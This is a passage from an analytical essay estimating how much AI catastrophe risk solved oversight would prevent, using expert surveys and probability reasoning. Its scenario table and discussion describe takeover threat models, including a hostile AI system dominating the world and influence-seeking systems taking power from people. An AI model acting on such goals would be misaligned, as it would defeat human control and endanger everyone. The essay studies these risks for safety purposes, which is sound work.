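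Hubinger calls his thoughts very rough, and he doesn't estimate how many takeovers would have an early cause. But his argument is a good reason to think that solving oversight would remove more of the risk than a simple division into stages suggests, at least for catastrophes that AI systems cause on purpose. It doesn't apply to a war or coup that people start themselves.

### What surveys can add

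The survey closest to this question is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

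The survey didn't mention solved oversight, but its scenarios differ a lot in how much a perfect overseer would help:

| Scenario | Would solved oversight prevent it? |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes, if the system has to submit its actions |
| Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, take it from people | Yes, if all of them have to submit their actions |
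| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | Mostly, though acceptable actions could still add up to a bad result |
| AI makes a war between people more likely or more destructive | Often not, because each side's overseer serves that side |
| People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war | Only if they need an overseen system and don't control its overseer |

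The median estimates for these five were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. The median respondent gave the three scenarios in which misaligned systems gain influence a combined probability of 50%.

Solving oversight would not necessarily halve the risk, even if exactly 50% of catastrophes happen in these ways. The risk could fall by less than half, because a world that avoids a hostile AI system can still have a war. It could also fall by more than half, since some of the other scenarios may involve oversight failures too.

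Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points. It would have been about 28 if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different answer. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing at random.

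Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single dominant system. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these respondents may now expect other catastrophes to happen first, while finding this scenario no less plausible in itself. That would be the same effect as in the table of futures, where a high early risk leaves few futures in which the later danger can arise.

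No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people to divide the total risk among scenarios in this way. The February 2026 survey collected answers from 59 people at a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Forty-three wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over, while the group on average leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

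People can want more money for a smaller danger if others have neglected it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that respondents consider human takeover the bigger danger. One respondent said they based their answers mainly on how neglected the dangers were.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds and saw each other's reasons between rounds. For each kind, they estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, first with no new safeguards and then with "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 18% to 11% for the centralisation of power.

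So these experts expected a substantial risk from concentrated power even after reasonable precautions, which fits the view that good oversight wouldn't be enough. But the study didn't specify the safeguards, and experts probably imagined different ones. It also set the bar for a catastrophe far below extinction or permanent disempowerment. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded that.

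The 24 estimates can't be added to get a total risk. Without new safeguards, 18 of the estimates were at least 10% and the other six were at least 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89% or more. If they tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

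### Overlapping scenarios and selected respondents

Many catastrophes would fit more than one category. If an AI system helps somebody make a biological weapon, the 2026 study could count the result under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks. If a misaligned system started a war, respondents to the 2021 survey would have to decide whether to attribute the catastrophe to the misalignment or to the war.

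The definition of a catastrophe was also unclear. A reader commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war that happened because nobody had built an aligned AI system in time to prevent it. The organisers had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realised this. Solving oversight could hardly prevent such a catastrophe unless it made people willing to build more AI.

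Overlap also makes it hard to set priorities by dividing up the risk. Another reader used the 2021 results to estimate that work on cooperation was half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that anyone could draw such conclusions, partly because some kinds of cooperation would make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Oversight could also reduce both risks, by preventing a takeover and by stopping a false report from starting a war.

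Survey estimates of the risk also depend on who answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. People who thought the question was silly may not have replied.

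People who join AI safety organisations usually already believe the danger is serious, and they may have joined because one particular scenario worried them. A commenter on the February 2026 survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and given them memos arguing for more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

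AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its surveys of AI researchers against a related criticism, that unconcerned people quit before finishing. Even if the least concerned 5% had left before the end and another 5% had then skipped a question about extinction, the median answer would still have been 5%. This is a good reply for people who started the survey, but not for those who ignored the invitation. It also addresses only the total risk, and a sample could get the total right while being badly wrong about how that total is divided.

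### Why the stages are not independent

If we calculate the effect of solved oversight by setting the early risk to zero, we assume that the later risk stays the same. Hubinger's argument suggests that it would fall. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives a reason it might rise: people who controlled an aligned system powerful enough to dominate humanity would have more power than anyone could be trusted with.

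Suppose 60% of futures fail early and 10% of the rest fail later, so that the total risk is 64%. Solving oversight would remove the early failures and cut the total to 10% if the later risk stayed the same. If it also raised the later risk to 30% by making coups and arms races more attractive, the total would be 30%, still less than half of what it was. The later risk would have to reach 64% to cancel the benefit.

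The futures that oversight saves from early failure may also be more likely than the others to fail later. Without perfect oversight, a future might get past the early stage because its governments are careful and its companies cooperate, which would help it later too. The 600 futures that fail early may have reckless companies and hostile governments, and perfect oversight wouldn't change that. If 80% of them go on to fail later, compared with 62.5% of the other 400, then 730 of the 1,000 futures still end in catastrophe, only 14% fewer than the original 850.

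Dividing the future into more stages doesn't necessarily improve an estimate. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* takes three premises from a report by Carlsmith, whose probabilities for them imply about a 5% chance of catastrophe. The reviewer assigns the same premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which imply a 77% chance. The two estimates use the same steps but differ by a factor of about 15.

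The review also warns of the multi-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a total that is too low. For example, five steps at 60% each give a total of about 8%. But each probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened. If the first step has a 60% chance and each of the other four is 95% likely once the steps before it have happened, the total is about 49%.
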